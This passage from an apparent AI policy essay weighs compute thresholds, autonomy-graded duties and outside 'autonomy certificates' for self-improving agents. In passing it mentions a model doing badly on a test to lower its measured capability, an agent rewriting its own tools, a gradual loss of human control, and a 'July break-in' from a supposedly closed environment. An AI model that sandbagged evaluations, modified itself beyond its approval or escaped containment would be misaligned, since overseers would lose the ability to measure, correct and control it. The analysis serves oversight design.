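Despite these problems, a bright line is useful because people can agree on it before anyone has a reason to bend it. Training compute is an especially convenient measure, because a developer can estimate it before a run begins and a model can't lower it by doing badly on a test. A line at self-improvement could also stop the process before it produces a system far more capable than people. Separate bans on weapons or cyberattacks might do little to restrain such a system once it existed.

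But a developer can stay just below a numerical threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall outside the American definition but be almost as capable as one trained with 10²⁶. Someone also has to enforce a clear limit. The cyber abilities that OpenAI reported for Astra seem close to what the scientists' line on cyberattacks forbids, but OpenAI released the model with safeguards, and no law prohibited the release.

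Kasirzadeh and Gabriel support duties that increase with a system's autonomy and efficacy, so that regulators don't burden harmless systems or neglect dangerous ones. They suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent with restricted autonomy, while a highly autonomous agent may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that companies build for themselves, adopting the five user roles and calling for stricter controls at higher levels. It also notes that such scales have a long history, from a ten-level one for controlling undersea vehicles remotely to the levels now used for driverless cars.

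A graded system requires somebody to rate each agent, and the rater will often be the company that wants to use it. Grading can also make a gradual loss of control look orderly. The insurer could move its employees from operators to observers in four steps and meet the requirements at every level, without anyone asking whether the last step should be allowed.

A scheme of graded duties can include a bright line. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and states the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. If the law required certificates, an agent that improved itself by rewriting its own tools would lose its permission to operate until someone outside the company had reviewed and approved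 the change.

A strict rule could also be slow and expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine made new versions of its agents in each of 80 rounds, so the rule would require at least 80 reviews per run, even if minor updates got a quicker check. Regulators might reasonably exempt experiments in a closed environment, where Feng and colleagues think even level 5 agents may be justified. Given the July break-in, the exemption would need independent evidence that the environment is closed.
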